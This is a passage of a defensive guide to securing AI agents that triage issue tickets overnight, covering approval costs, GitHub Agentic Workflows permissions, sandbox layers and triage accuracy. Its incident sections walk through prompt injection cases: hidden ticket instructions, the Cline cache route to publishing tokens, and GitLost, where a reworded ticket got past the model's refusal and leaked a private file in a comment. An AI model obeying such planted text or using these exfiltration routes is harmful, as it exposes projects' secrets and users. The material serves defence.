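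The agent still shouldn't close tickets by itself, because the closures are as risky as before. Each closure loses an average of 4.8 minutes without approval and 4.82 minutes with a tired approver, including her time. Her approval no longer protects the team, so it has to reduce the risk in some other way.

A reviewer who clicks without reading can even make the rule misleadingly favor requiring approval. If each click takes two seconds and prevents a loss of 0.48 minutes, it is well worth the time, but the team still loses an average of about 4.4 minutes per closure. So the team also has to decide whether it can accept the expected loss that gets past the reviewer, (1 − *d*) × *e* × *C*.

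One remedy is to ask the reviewer for approval less often. In the 2 a.m. run, letting the agent apply the eleven labels without approval removes more than half of her list and, by the numbers above, adds less than a minute of expected trouble a night. The nine remaining items all deserve some thought.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by simulation. When the simulated reviewer tires as requests pile up, the safest policy is to send her only some of the actions. This result follows from the assumption that she tires, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how real people behave. A project that keeps to Apache Magpie's rule could still get part of the benefit by listing closures first and labels last.

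A team can also make the closures less dangerous. It could restrict the agent to duplicates with identical error messages, which should lower *e*, or limit it to a few closures each night. Better still, the agent could add a "possible duplicate" label and leave the ticket open. A mistake then does about as much harm as any other wrong label, so the approval is unnecessary.

An automated check could replace some human review. Anthropic's check caught 89% of dangerous commands, far more than its testers did, but Anthropic had earlier found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the check for high-stakes infrastructure. A team that wants a second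 model to vet ticket closures would have to test it on wrongly closed tickets, because those are errors of judgement and may look nothing like dangerous commands.

The team also needs to know how often its own reviewer catches wrong closures, which it can measure with Anthropic's method. It can occasionally add a wrong closure to the morning list, set up so that approving it does nothing, and count how many of these she refuses. With the numbers used here, requiring approval is no longer worthwhile once she catches fewer than about one in ten.

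## Enforcing the limits with permissions

Writing "do not close tickets" in an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that it will leave tickets open. The agent would probably comply on most nights, but the model reads the instruction as text, along with the text of 40 tickets. It may misread the instruction, lose track of it late in a long run, or follow a ticket whose author wrote the opposite. Apache Magpie holds that no prompt wording removes the danger from hostile text.

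The agent's credentials and tools determine what it can do. If its token is read-only, GitHub will reject any attempt to close an issue.

Credentials alone are often too coarse to enforce these limits. GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows that the jobs that label, comment on and create tickets all need the same "issues: write" permission. Closing a ticket needs it too, so a token that lets an agent label tickets also lets it close them. To allow labeling but not closing, a team needs software between the agent and the tracker that forwards only the permitted requests.

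### How a label gets from the agent to the ticket

GitHub Agentic Workflows is software of this kind that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. GitHub announced a technical preview on February 13, 2026, according to @IT's *GitHub、IssueやPull Requestの処理を自動化する「GitHub Agentic Workflows」テクニカルプレビュー公開* (2026). The public preview followed in June. The product has been generally available on GitHub's Free, Team and Enterprise plans since October 28, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026).

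According to *Under the hood* (2026), GitHub's engineers designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. The example below follows a single "bug" label on ticket 17 through this design.

1. **Compiling.** A maintainer writes a file with settings at the top and plain-English instructions below. A compiler turns it into an ordinary Actions workflow. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects a file that gives the agent write permission.
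2. **Trigger and authorisation.** At 2 a.m. the timer starts the workflow. When a person's ticket or comment starts a run instead, the workflow checks that person's role and permissions before it starts the agent.
3. **The agent job.** The agent works in a container with a read-only token and a short list of websites it can reach. Even the credential for the language model sits outside the container, in a proxy. The agent reads ticket 17, decides that it describes a bug and calls a labelling tool, which only adds a line of structured data to a file. GitHub's name for a write requested in this way is a safe output.
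4. **Threat detection.** When the agent has finished, a separate job gives the file to a second AI agent, which looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. It has no write permission either.
5. **The write job.** A last job, which does hold "issues: write", compares each request with the settings, strips out secrets and forbidden links, and applies what is left. Only now does the label appear on ticket 17.

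The write job uses fixed rules and no language model, so it won't follow instructions hidden in a hostile ticket. Threat detection is weaker, because by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent and may miss the same attacks. GitHub's *Threat Detection* explains that a team can choose a different engine, add conventional scanners or turn the check off. If the check finds a threat or crashes, none of the run's writes go ahead. One suspicious comment can therefore block a whole night's labels, but on an issue tracker that does little harm.

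According to Rojas, a team can also require a reviewer's approval before any write job runs. This is a coarse form of "propose", since the reviewer approves a whole job rather than each ticket. For a first trial, the setting "staged: true" previews every write without applying any.

### A triage configuration, line by line

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) includes a triage agent with about a dozen lines of settings. Apache CloudStack, an open-source cloud platform, runs a copy around 14:00 on weekdays, as Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* shows. The version below adapts the agent to the 2 a.m. run.

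```yaml
on:
  schedule: daily around 02:00
  skip-if-match:
    query: "is:issue is:open label:unreviewed"
    max: 40
timeout-minutes: 20
permissions:
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues, labels]
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, documentation, question, unreviewed]
    target: "*"
    max: 40
  add-comment:
    target: "*"
    max: 4
```

| Setting | What it prevents |
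|---|---|
| `schedule` | Strangers starting runs by opening tickets |
| `skip-if-match` | A new run while 40 or more of the agent's earlier labels still await review |
| `timeout-minutes` | A stuck agent working until morning |
| `issues: read` | The agent changing a ticket directly |
| `toolsets` | The agent using GitHub tools that triage doesn't need |
| `allowed` | Invented labels, and labels that start other software |
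| `max` under `add-labels` | One bad run relabelling the whole backlog |
| `max` under `add-comment` | A flood of notifications |

The "unreviewed" label is an addition to GitHub's example. Under the instructions, the agent adds it to every ticket it labels, and a maintainer removes it after checking. GitHub's *Triggers* describes the skip rule as a search that runs before the agent starts. Used with this label, the rule helps keep "act and report" under human review, because the agent stops labelling when nobody is reading its reports.

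GitHub's example leaves both caps at their defaults, which GitHub's *Safe Outputs* currently lists as five labelling calls and one comment per run. At five tickets a night, 40 tickets would take eight nights. A team should raise the cap only as far as a busy night requires, because the cap also limits the damage a bad run can do with that action.

The allowed labels in GitHub's example include "good-first-issue", which Bitcoin Core deleted after the label attracted low-quality AI-written pull requests. Copying the list without checking each label would be a mistake.

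The `target` lines grant the most access. A run started by a timer isn't tied to a particular ticket, so the agent needs permission to label all of them, and one hostile ticket could lead it to mislabel 39 others. Starting a run for each new ticket would let the target stay at its default, which is the ticket that triggered the run. A hijacked agent could then change only that ticket. However, this would mean more runs, and strangers could start them by opening tickets.

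@IT relays advice to start with low-risk outputs such as comments and reports, and to add pull requests later. Comments are low-risk only compared with code, so a team that keeps new comments at "propose" should delete the last three lines.

### Writes that get past the list

The instruction "do not close tickets" was supposed to prevent closures, and the configuration does this by leaving closing off its list of allowed writes. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, explains that the system blocks any write missing from the list, so if the agent requests a closure, nothing happens.

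GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents a `close-issue` output, but `update-issue` can also close tickets if the team enables its status field. If a file has no `safe-outputs` section, GitHub automatically lets the agent create one ticket per run, so a team that wants a read-only agent has to set `create-issue: false`.

The caps also apply to each run separately. If two automations keep undoing each other's work, as they did on Gemini CLI's tickets, and each round is a new run, a limit of one comment per run won't stop them. The runs themselves also need a limit, and an example from GitHub allows five an hour. At one comment per run, that allows at most 120 comments a day, which is still far too many but well below the thousands of entries on one Gemini CLI ticket.

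As a backstop, GitHub's default spending limits stop a run at 1,000 AI credits ($10) and a workflow at 5,000 credits in 24 hours.

### Making the agent skip tickets

GitHub's triage example tells the agent to skip tickets that already have one of the labels or an assignee. Like "do not close tickets", these rules are instructions the model may not follow. The `skip-if-match` setting can't enforce them, because it skips a whole run rather than individual tickets.

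If the agent ignores the rule and labels an assigned ticket, it does little harm, because the engineer who owns the ticket can fix the label. For closures, the team needs an enforced limit, and `close-issue` can block the closure of any ticket that lacks a particular label.

A team can use this to enforce "propose". The agent lists stale tickets overnight, and in the morning a maintainer puts the label "ok-to-close" on those she agrees should be closed. On its next run, the agent may close only tickets with that label. The team leaves "ok-to-close" off the agent's own list of allowed labels, so the agent can't approve its own proposals. The team must also keep the label out of ticket templates, because strangers can use them.

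### Apache Magpie's layers and Astro's two tokens

Apache Magpie's agent works in a session with a maintainer, often on her own computer, where it could reach her passwords, keys and private files. Magpie's layers of protection deal mainly with that risk.

- **Clean environment.** A wrapper removes every environment variable that the project hasn't approved. Without it, a maintainer who once typed her GitHub token into a terminal might pass it to every program the agent starts from there.
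- **Filesystem and network sandbox.** The operating system blocks files outside the project folder and a few permitted paths, and websites the project hasn't approved.
- **Tool permissions.** The agent's host program refuses listed commands and files.
- **Forced confirmation.** The host program stops and asks the maintainer before any command that changes something other people can see.

In the third layer, a rule against the command `curl`, which fetches web pages, catches careless attempts, but an agent can still fetch a page with a line of Python. Apache Magpie therefore calls such rules advisory and relies on the sandbox for enforcement.

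The same weakness seems to affect the fourth layer, which also works by recognising commands. The sandbox can't make up for this, because the agent needs to reach GitHub to do its job. According to Magpie, permission to reach github.com also covers creating a public repository. If the agent has a token with write access, a short script might close a ticket without using the command that triggers the question.

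Nobody is there to answer the question at 2 a.m. A team using Magpie's design overnight should give the agent a read-only token, collect its drafts and apply them in a morning session. This makes the design fairly similar to GitHub's, since the overnight agent can only make requests in both. The remaining difference is that a maintainer decides which requests take effect with Magpie, while GitHub leaves the decision to a program that follows rules a maintainer wrote earlier.

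Astro, an open-source web framework, takes a third approach by giving its triage action separate read and write tokens. In the action's settings, Astro supplies the built-in GitHub token as the `read-token` and a bot account's token as the `write-token`. Phillips describes the action, which other projects can install, in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count*.

However, naming a setting `read-token` doesn't make the token read-only. The built-in token can do whatever the workflow's permissions allow, so a team copying this setup has to restrict those permissions separately. The workflow also passes both tokens to the same step. GitHub warns that everything in an action normally shares one trust domain, so a rogue agent may be able to reach credentials meant for other parts. Astro's setup therefore relies on the action's own code to keep the write token away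 from the agent, while GitHub's separate jobs don't.

Labels applied with the bot's token can also start other workflows, unlike those applied with the built-in token. Astro's pipeline may well need this, because it uses labels to track each ticket's progress. A team that only wants its tickets sorted doesn't need it and should use the built-in token for writing too.

### Jira and Linear

GitHub's workflows can also write to Jira and Linear, and the agent never receives the credentials for either. The limits for Jira differ a good deal from those for Linear.

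In Jira, the agent can create a ticket, edit its summary or description, comment on it, and add a label. GitHub offers no way for the agent to change a ticket's status or priority, or to assign it. So the agent can't close a ticket or move one into a column that starts another agent, however the team configures the agent.

The Jira settings, though, have no list of allowed labels or projects. They cap each kind of write and offer a preview mode, but the agent names the ticket or project itself. Limits on where it can write have to come from Jira, where administrators set permissions for each project. The team should create an account for the agent, give it access to one project and use that account's API token. With a maintainer's token, the agent could write under her name in every project where she can write. Jira also has scoped tokens, which can do less than the account that owns them.

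Linear's limits are much tighter, and GitHub still calls the integration experimental. The team fixes the destination for new tickets in the settings, and the agent can comment on or edit only a ticket named there, such as ENG-123. It can't add labels. This would suit an agent that posts a nightly report on one ticket, but not one that triages 40 tickets. The integration uses a personal API key, so the agent again needs its own account.

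A team can instead use the agents built into Jira or Linear. It then has to check the same things in the vendor's settings: which account the agent acts under, which projects that account can change, and whether the team can let the agent label tickets without also letting it close them.

### Mistakes the limits allow

In the configuration above, the agent may post four comments a night, and all four could be wrong. It might tell a reporter that version 3.2 fixed her crash when it didn't, and the comment would pass every check because it contains no secret, forbidden link or malicious code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists this among the remaining risks and suggests monitoring and periodic review.

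The protections also cover only writes that go through them. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't extend to direct write permissions or custom jobs, both of which a team can still add to a workflow. Anyone who can change the configuration file can also change the limits. A two-character edit raises `max` from 4 to 400, so the file needs the same review as code, by someone who knows what each line is for.

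Disclosure is harder to prevent. The checks look for text formatted like passwords and keys, and GitHub's specification acknowledges that they may miss unfamiliar formats. A customer's name has no distinctive format for them to detect. If the agent can read a private support tracker and finds the same crash there, it may try to help by adding to the public ticket that a named bank has the problem too. This can happen without an attack, even when the agent uses only its permitted tools. Apache Magpie treats this as a privacy failure distinct from a security one, because the agent did the right thing "with the wrong audience".

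An attacker can cause the same result deliberately. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* reports that the GitLost attack, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026, used a public ticket to steer a workflow that could read private repositories and comment publicly.

The most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can read. An agent that comments on a public tracker should have access only to material the public can already see. If the team also wants help with private support tickets, it should run a second agent that has its own token and cannot post publicly.

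## Protecting an agent that reads tickets from strangers

A language model reads its instructions and the tickets in one stream of text, and on a public tracker anyone with an account can add to that stream. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to notice if it starts doing something no maintainer asked for.

In June 2026, Microsoft reported injection attempts in public repositories that use AI tools from several vendors. One attacker put the malicious instructions in a part of the ticket that the model reads but browsers don't display, so a maintainer who opened the ticket would have seen nothing odd. In another case, a ticket got an AI bot to propose a change to a documentation site. If anyone had merged the change, it would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The target was a copy of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

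### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a triage agent, built on Claude Code, to respond to new tickets. They switched off Claude Code's usual check that a ticket's author has write access, so that anyone's ticket would get a response, and gave the triage agent a shell, file editing and web access.

The agent's GitHub token could write to tickets but only read the code, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident. However, the triage job shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Anyone who took over the triage agent could tamper with those files and reach the nightly publishing credentials, which could also publish ordinary releases.

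Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. In *Clinejection*, he describes three more attempts to reach Cline, none of which got a substantive reply. He published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. The management page showed no active tokens, so the replacement seemed to have worked. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

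On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool, which stayed up for about eight hours. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, though one machine can download a package more than once. The only change from the previous release was that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the users hadn't asked for, but whoever published it could have used the same token to distribute malware.

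The attacker may have got in through the triage agent, but this isn't certain. Khan calls it the most obvious route, and he found suspicious failures in the nightly release job from January 31 to February 3, before he had published anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that someone "reportedly" exploited the agent. The flaw is well established, because Khan took over the agent in a copy of the repository every time he tried.

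Cline has since dropped AI triage, and any future automation will be read-only with no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access." Cline's release jobs no longer use the cache or long-lived npm tokens, and staff now test that an old credential has stopped working.

### A leak through a permitted comment

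Levi's *GitLost* describes how researchers at Noma Security tested an agent with far fewer tools. The agent ran in a workflow built on GitHub Agentic Workflows and could read the organisation's repositories, including private ones, and post a comment. The researchers opened a public ticket that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. After an automation assigned the ticket, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. The repositories belonged to Noma, so the test exposed nobody else's data.

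GitHub's safe outputs didn't prevent this, because the workflow's settings allowed comments and the leaked file didn't look like a password. The model's training led it to refuse some versions of the request, but it complied after a small change in wording.

Noma published the findings on July 6, 2026, with GitHub's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). At first, GitHub didn't answer press questions or add the warning Noma had proposed for its documentation, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. By July 30, GitHub had updated the documentation to describe the risky setup but had not issued a security advisory, according to Callahan's *GitLost* (2026).

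GitHub therefore seems to regard GitLost as a configuration mistake, and Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) takes a similar view. This view has some merit because, by default, GitHub lets an agent read only the current repository and public ones. A team has to supply another credential before the agent can read other private repositories, but it might do that for an ordinary reason, such as checking whether a bug comes from a private library. The mistake is easy to make because neither the reading permission nor the commenting permission looks dangerous alone.

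### How common the weakness is

In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 13,392 workflows that use AI, from 10,792 repositories. They built a tool that traces whether an outsider's text can reach the model and then affect what the workflow does. It flagged 519 workflows, and a manual review confirmed 496 (3.7% of all those examined) as exploitable. The review didn't involve attacking live projects, and some of these workflows may be harder to exploit in practice, for example because they no longer run.

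Tickets were the entry point in 429 of the 496 cases. In 391, an attacker could get the workflow to change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment. In 307, they could get it to run commands or tools.

The 3.7% is a share of all the workflows, most of which gave outsiders no such route. The tool found a route in 881 workflows, and only 362 of those had an effective check on who could start them. Teams often have to build this check themselves, because most of the ready-made components for AI workflows, which GitHub calls actions, don't include one. Of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues analysed, only 21 gave explicit control over who may trigger them.

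A check that is on by default seems to make a large difference. Claude Code's action, which has one, appeared in 5,212 workflows but only 13 confirmed cases (about 0.25%). GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which has none, appeared in 795 workflows and 393 confirmed cases (about 50%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since teams use the two actions for different jobs and many of the `ai-inference` workflows are copies.

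Vulnerable workflows spread when teams copy them. Ninety-three of the flagged workflows reused an old GitHub template that GitHub had already corrected. More than 100 others had adopted Google's official triage example or a close variant. In that example, a script checked that the model had chosen valid labels but didn't check that the ticket was one of those it had been asked to triage. A hostile ticket could therefore cause someone else's ticket to be relabeled. Google has fixed the example, but teams that copied it earlier have to fix their own versions.

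Microsoft's main finding was that Claude Code's action removed credentials from the environment in which the agent ran shell commands but didn't give the agent's file-reading tool the same protection. An attacker could use a ticket to make the agent read and expose the key that the workflow used to pay for the model, and possibly other credentials. Microsoft reported the gap on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5. Before the fix, a team could have lost a key even if it had given its agent only "read" tools, reasonably assuming that reading was harmless.

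### Three things to keep apart

The Cline, GitLost and Microsoft cases look quite different, but each agent had the same three things.

| Case | Text from strangers | Something worth stealing | A way to send it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Any new ticket | The model key and, through the cache, publishing credentials | Shell and web access |
| GitLost | A ticket in a public repository | Private repositories | A public comment |
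| Microsoft's test | Tickets, comments and pull requests | The model key | A comment, a web request or a public log |

An unattended run should never combine untrusted text, access to secrets or private data, and a way to send information out. The theft requires all three. Without untrusted text, an outsider can't direct the agent. Without access to secrets or private data, there is nothing to take, and without a way to send information out, whatever the agent reads stays inside the run. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Levi uses the same term for GitLost in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* and points out that the comment itself was the way out.

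Microsoft recommends a stricter version called the Agents Rule of Two, in which the third item also covers changing anything. Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and confidential account records, and the only action it can take is to change priorities on a private tracker. Willison's version allows this because no outsider can see the result. Microsoft's forbids it because an email could get the agent to lower the priority of another customer's urgent ticket, using the confidential records to choose which one. The stricter version suits unattended tracker work better, since nearly everything a triage agent does changes the tracker.

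Neither version prevents sabotage, such as one hostile ticket getting the agent to mislabel the rest. The nightly caps and the "propose" setting have to limit that damage.

### Applying the rule to the 2 a.m. run

A triage agent for a public project can't easily avoid reading strangers' text, because its job is to sort that text, and it has to produce some output. It can more easily give up access to private data, which it needs least, because it can recognise a crash report or a duplicate from public tickets and public code.

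The configuration in the previous section needs two changes, both to the settings for reading from GitHub:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues, labels]
    allowed-repos: current
    min-integrity: none
```

The `allowed-repos` line restricts the agent to the project's own repository. Without it, the agent can read everything its token can access. That may be very little today, but the line still protects the team if someone later swaps in a token with broader access.

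The last line overrides a default that could make the triage agent nearly useless. On public repositories, GitHub hides content from the agent unless the author is an owner, member or collaborator, or a maintainer has approved the content. Without the line, the agent would skip most of the 40 new tickets, and the team might think few had arrived overnight. Setting the minimum to `none` lets in tickets from everyone except blocked users, which is acceptable only because this agent has nothing private to reveal.

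GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests the middle setting, `unapproved`, for triage because it excludes accounts with no history but admits regular contributors. This reduces spam as well as attacks. But it also excludes the many real bug reports that come from people who have never contributed to the project, and a patient attacker can get past it by making a small contribution first.

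A team that wants its agent to use private data can instead keep the default filter on strangers' text, so that a maintainer reads each outsider's ticket and adds an approval label before the agent sees it. This is safer, but the reviewing takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. The maintainer has to read the ticket's raw text, because it may contain instructions that her browser doesn't show. As with "ok-to-close", the approval label must not be on the list of labels the agent can apply.

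| Defence | What it removes | What the team gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the agent only trusted authors' tickets | Strangers' text | Overnight triage of most outside reports | A maintainer approves hidden text, or someone steals her account |
| Let the agent read only the public repository | Private data | Matching bugs to private support tickets or paying customers | Someone adds a stronger credential later |
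| Remove the shell and web access | Two ways out, and a way to find secrets | Reproducing crashes | A comment can still carry data out |
| Allow only labels from a fixed list | Nearly all of the way out | Questions to reporters | Wrong labels, and a very small leak |
| Hold comments for approval | The public comment, if the reviewer reads it | An answer before morning | A tired reviewer approves the leak |

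An agent without web access can still leak credentials if it has a shell and can post comments. GitHub warns that a hijacked agent with a shell can search configuration files and logs for credentials, then hide them in a public ticket or comment. A team that wants its agent to reproduce crashes should have it do so in a separate environment that contains no credentials.

The "very small leak" in the fourth row could be about 15 characters of plain text a night, enough for a short password but far too little for a source file. If three labels can each be present or absent, a ticket's labels can encode 3 bits, so forty tickets can encode 120 bits. To use this channel, an attacker would need the agent to have access to secrets and to follow an elaborate scheme accurately.

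### Defences that only reduce the risk

The easiest defence is an instruction telling the agent to treat tickets as data and ignore any commands in them. Microsoft recommends including one as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks. Wang and colleagues did not count it as a protection when assessing workflows, because the model may not follow it. A team should therefore include the instruction but choose permissions as if it weren't there.

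Newer models may well resist more attacks than Claude Opus 4.5, the model Khan tested, but attackers can keep trying. If a model resists 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker can easily open 100 tickets, though on a small project somebody would probably notice.

Filters that look for suspicious wording have a similar weakness. GitHub Next calls this filtering a cat-and-mouse game in which attackers rephrase their text or split it across several fields. A filter strict enough to catch most of these attacks would also block legitimate reports, such as a ticket about a prompt injection bug in the project's own code.

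Scanning what the agent sends out is worth doing because it takes almost no effort. GitHub (2025) added a scan for secrets to the server that connects AI tools to its platform, and said that it won't stop leaks of other data. It wouldn't have recognised the private file in the GitLost case. It can also miss secrets. In Microsoft's test, the agent altered the key before printing it, and GitHub's secret scanner didn't detect it.

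GitHub is working on a defence that would address GitLost more directly. According to GitHub Next, the system tags data from a private repository with its source, and an agent that reads the data takes on the tag. A write counts as safe only if the destination has all of the agent's tags, so an agent that had read a private repository couldn't post to a public ticket, however its comment was worded. GitHub Next says the system tracks these tags but doesn't yet block unsafe writes. Until it does, the project's team has to keep private data away from the public-facing agent.

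### Strangers' text that arrives indirectly

Making a tracker private may not keep strangers' text out of it. Many companies have a support form or email address that turns customers' messages into tickets. GitHub Next treats everything in a private repository as approved, so a stranger's message copied there would pass the default filter. Strangers' text can also arrive in error reports. Callahan describes an attack, which Tenet Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026, that hijacked coding agents through messages in Sentry, a service that collects software errors. A team should ask who could have written any part of what the agent reads, including logs and attachments.

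Two agents can also break the rule together even if neither breaks it alone. Suppose the overnight agent reads strangers' tickets and summarizes each one, with no access to private data. A second agent reads the summaries but not the original tickets, looks up related private tickets and posts a public reply. If a hostile instruction from a ticket survives in its summary, it reaches an agent that can read private data and publish it.

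GitHub's filter could make this worse, because a team can list bots as trusted, and the filter then treats their content as approved even if it quotes a stranger. The team should keep the triage bot off that list and apply the three-part rule to the whole chain of agents. In this example, the simplest fix is to have the second agent save its replies as private drafts for a maintainer to check.

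## Triaging tickets overnight: labels, duplicates, priority, owners and closing

With its permissions and reading limits in place, the agent can start on the 40 new tickets. One run has six steps.

1. **Select.** The agent takes open tickets that have no labels and no assignee, oldest first. It keeps a fingerprint of each ticket's text, so that a restarted run skips finished tickets but looks again at any that someone has edited.
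2. **Retrieve.** A search finds older tickets that resemble the new one.
3. **Classify.** The agent picks labels from a fixed list and judges the ticket's validity, duplicates, priority and owner.
4. **Record.** For each decision it writes down a reason, the evidence and its confidence.
5. **Apply or propose.** The write job applies the permitted changes, and the rest go on the morning list.
6. **Stop at the cap.** The agent leaves the remaining tickets untouched, and the next run takes them first.

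Retrieval matters most for duplicates, because the agent can't reread the whole backlog for every new ticket. A search by meaning can match "dies on launch" to "crash at startup", while a search by words finds tickets with the same error code. *TianoForge* (Siavash, Boult and Moin, 2026) runs both searches and scores each older ticket by adding up 1/(60 + its rank) from the two lists. A ticket that ranks first in one list and third in the other scores 0.032, ahead of one that ranks second and fiftieth (0.025). The model then reads only the five tickets with the highest scores.

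### Labels

The obvious way to test an agent's labels is to compare them with the ones maintainers chose. Precision is the share of the agent's labels that match, and recall is the share of the maintainers' labels that the agent also applied. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

*LabelMate* (Johnston, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared labels chosen by three small open models with the maintainers' labels on 3,290 tickets from 30 popular GitHub repositories. The best F1 was only 0.60, partly because the maintainers' labels were not always the best description of the ticket. For example, Spring Boot's developers gave the label "type: task" to a request to run the project's Docker tests in parallel. Models that chose "type: enhancement" and "theme: containers" described the ticket better, but both labels were counted as errors.

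One of the researchers then checked 67 tickets by hand. In 24 of them, at least one combination of model and prompt had produced more detailed labels than the developers. This was a generous test, since any of several combinations could beat the developers on each ticket, and a more detailed label isn't always more useful. Still, a team may have chosen its old labels in haste, so an agent's mismatches with them aren't necessarily errors. A fresh sample that maintainers label first, as suggested earlier, is a fairer test.

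The fixed list is essential because nobody can filter a backlog by thousands of labels. When Johnston and colleagues let the models invent labels for 13,210 tickets, each model produced between 5,925 and 8,020 different ones and used about 60% of them only once. The researchers merged these into 275 labels and reported 89.84% accuracy, but another language model judged the accuracy, so the figure partly measures how well two models agree.

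Examples from the project also help. The best of the three models reached an F1 of 0.60 when given 19 similar older tickets with their labels, compared with 0.43 when given the project's full label list instead.

Even if one label in ten is wrong, approving each label would take more time than it saves, based on the figures used earlier. Labels that don't trigger other software can therefore stay at act and report.

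### Owners and priorities

*TianoForge* covers the other four decisions. Siavash and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 75 bugs from EDK II, an open-source project for the firmware that starts a computer. They ran each model with two prompting set-ups. System A mostly used fixed examples or the project's other recent bugs, while System B looked up cases similar to each new bug, mostly in the project's old Bugzilla tracker.

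| Decision | Bugs tested | Best result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 37 | 97.3% accuracy | 36 right out of 37 |
| Duplicate | 75 | Precision 1.0, recall 0.5 | One of two true pairs found, with no false flags |
| Priority | 75 | Macro-F1 0.62 | 64% right |
| Invalid report | 75 | Macro-F1 0.65 | One of four found, with one false flag |

Macro-F1 is the average of each category's F1 score, so doing badly on the 15 high-priority bugs counts as much as doing badly on the 32 medium-priority ones.

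System A produced all of these results. Looking up old Bugzilla cases made nine of the ten models less accurate on priority, probably because the old tracker followed different conventions. A team should draw its examples from recent tickets.

The 97% accuracy for assigning owners comes from only 37 tickets, 36 of them correct, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 86% to almost 100%. It was also the best result from 20 combinations of model and set-up, and the next-best model reached 88%. The prompt included handwritten hints, such as which developer handles physical-memory bugs in a particular package. A team can write similar hints for its own project, but it shouldn't expect 97% without them.

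If the model named somebody outside the list of known developers, the software assigned the bug to the first developer on the list. On a live tracker, that person would be assigned every bug for which the model named an unknown developer. The agent should leave such tickets unassigned.

Results for priority are much weaker. The most accurate model was right 67% of the time, compared with 43% for always answering "medium". When Siavash and colleagues ran all four decisions in sequence on the 37 bugs with known owners, macro-F1 for priority fell to 0.487. They had refined the priority rules by repeatedly adjusting the prompt, apparently on the same bugs, so results might be worse on a new project.

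For this reason, priority changes in both directions should start at propose. Under the earlier table, the agent could raise a priority on its own, because a wrong increase only makes an engineer look at a ticket unnecessarily. But with a third of priorities wrong, a half-minute approval saves time on average even if each mistake wastes just two minutes.

Siavash and colleagues also report cutting triage time by 99.95%, from about 11 days to 7 minutes. The 11 days are the average time a bug waited for its first owner, while the 7 minutes are the computing time for all 37 bugs. A proposed priority will still have to wait for someone to approve it.

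### Duplicates

The perfect precision for duplicates is based on a single correct pair. An agent whose flags were right only half the time would have an even chance of the same score. The researchers found both true pairs by checking bugs that the models had flagged, so the count excludes any duplicate that every model missed, and the true recall may be below 0.5.

The absence of false flags is slightly more informative. With no mistakes on about 70 unrelated bugs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%, or one or two wrong flags in a night of 40 tickets.

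*Detecting Duplicate Effort in GitHub Contributions* used more data, from 15 popular repositories. A model trained to find duplicates compared tickets and pull requests, with 93.9% accuracy and 90.5% recall. A team can't tell from these figures how many of the model's flags would be wrong on its own tracker, where duplicates may be rarer than in the test.

*I let the AI close duplicate issues. Then I turned that off*, a practitioner's account, reports a test of an agent called FixClaw on 50 hand-labelled tickets. Its author runs FixClaw and sells triage systems. The agent found 85% of the duplicates, and 92% of the tickets it flagged as duplicates were duplicates. If each of the five flags in the 2 a.m. run independently has a 92% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.92^5, or about 66%. An agent that closed the flagged tickets by itself would therefore close at least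 one wrongly on about one such night in three.

FixClaw originally searched for duplicates by meaning alone and flagged too many tickets that only shared a topic. Now it applies the "duplicate" label only if the titles also match exactly. Otherwise, it applies "possible-duplicate" and queues the ticket for review. *TianoForge* has a stricter definition, which requires two bugs to share a root cause in the same component. Two reports that the app freezes may not meet it, since they may have nothing else in common.

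The bot for Zed, a code editor, also looks for candidate duplicates in a list of "duplicate magnets", known bugs that attract repeat reports. It checks this list before searching recent tickets, and comments only on high-confidence matches.

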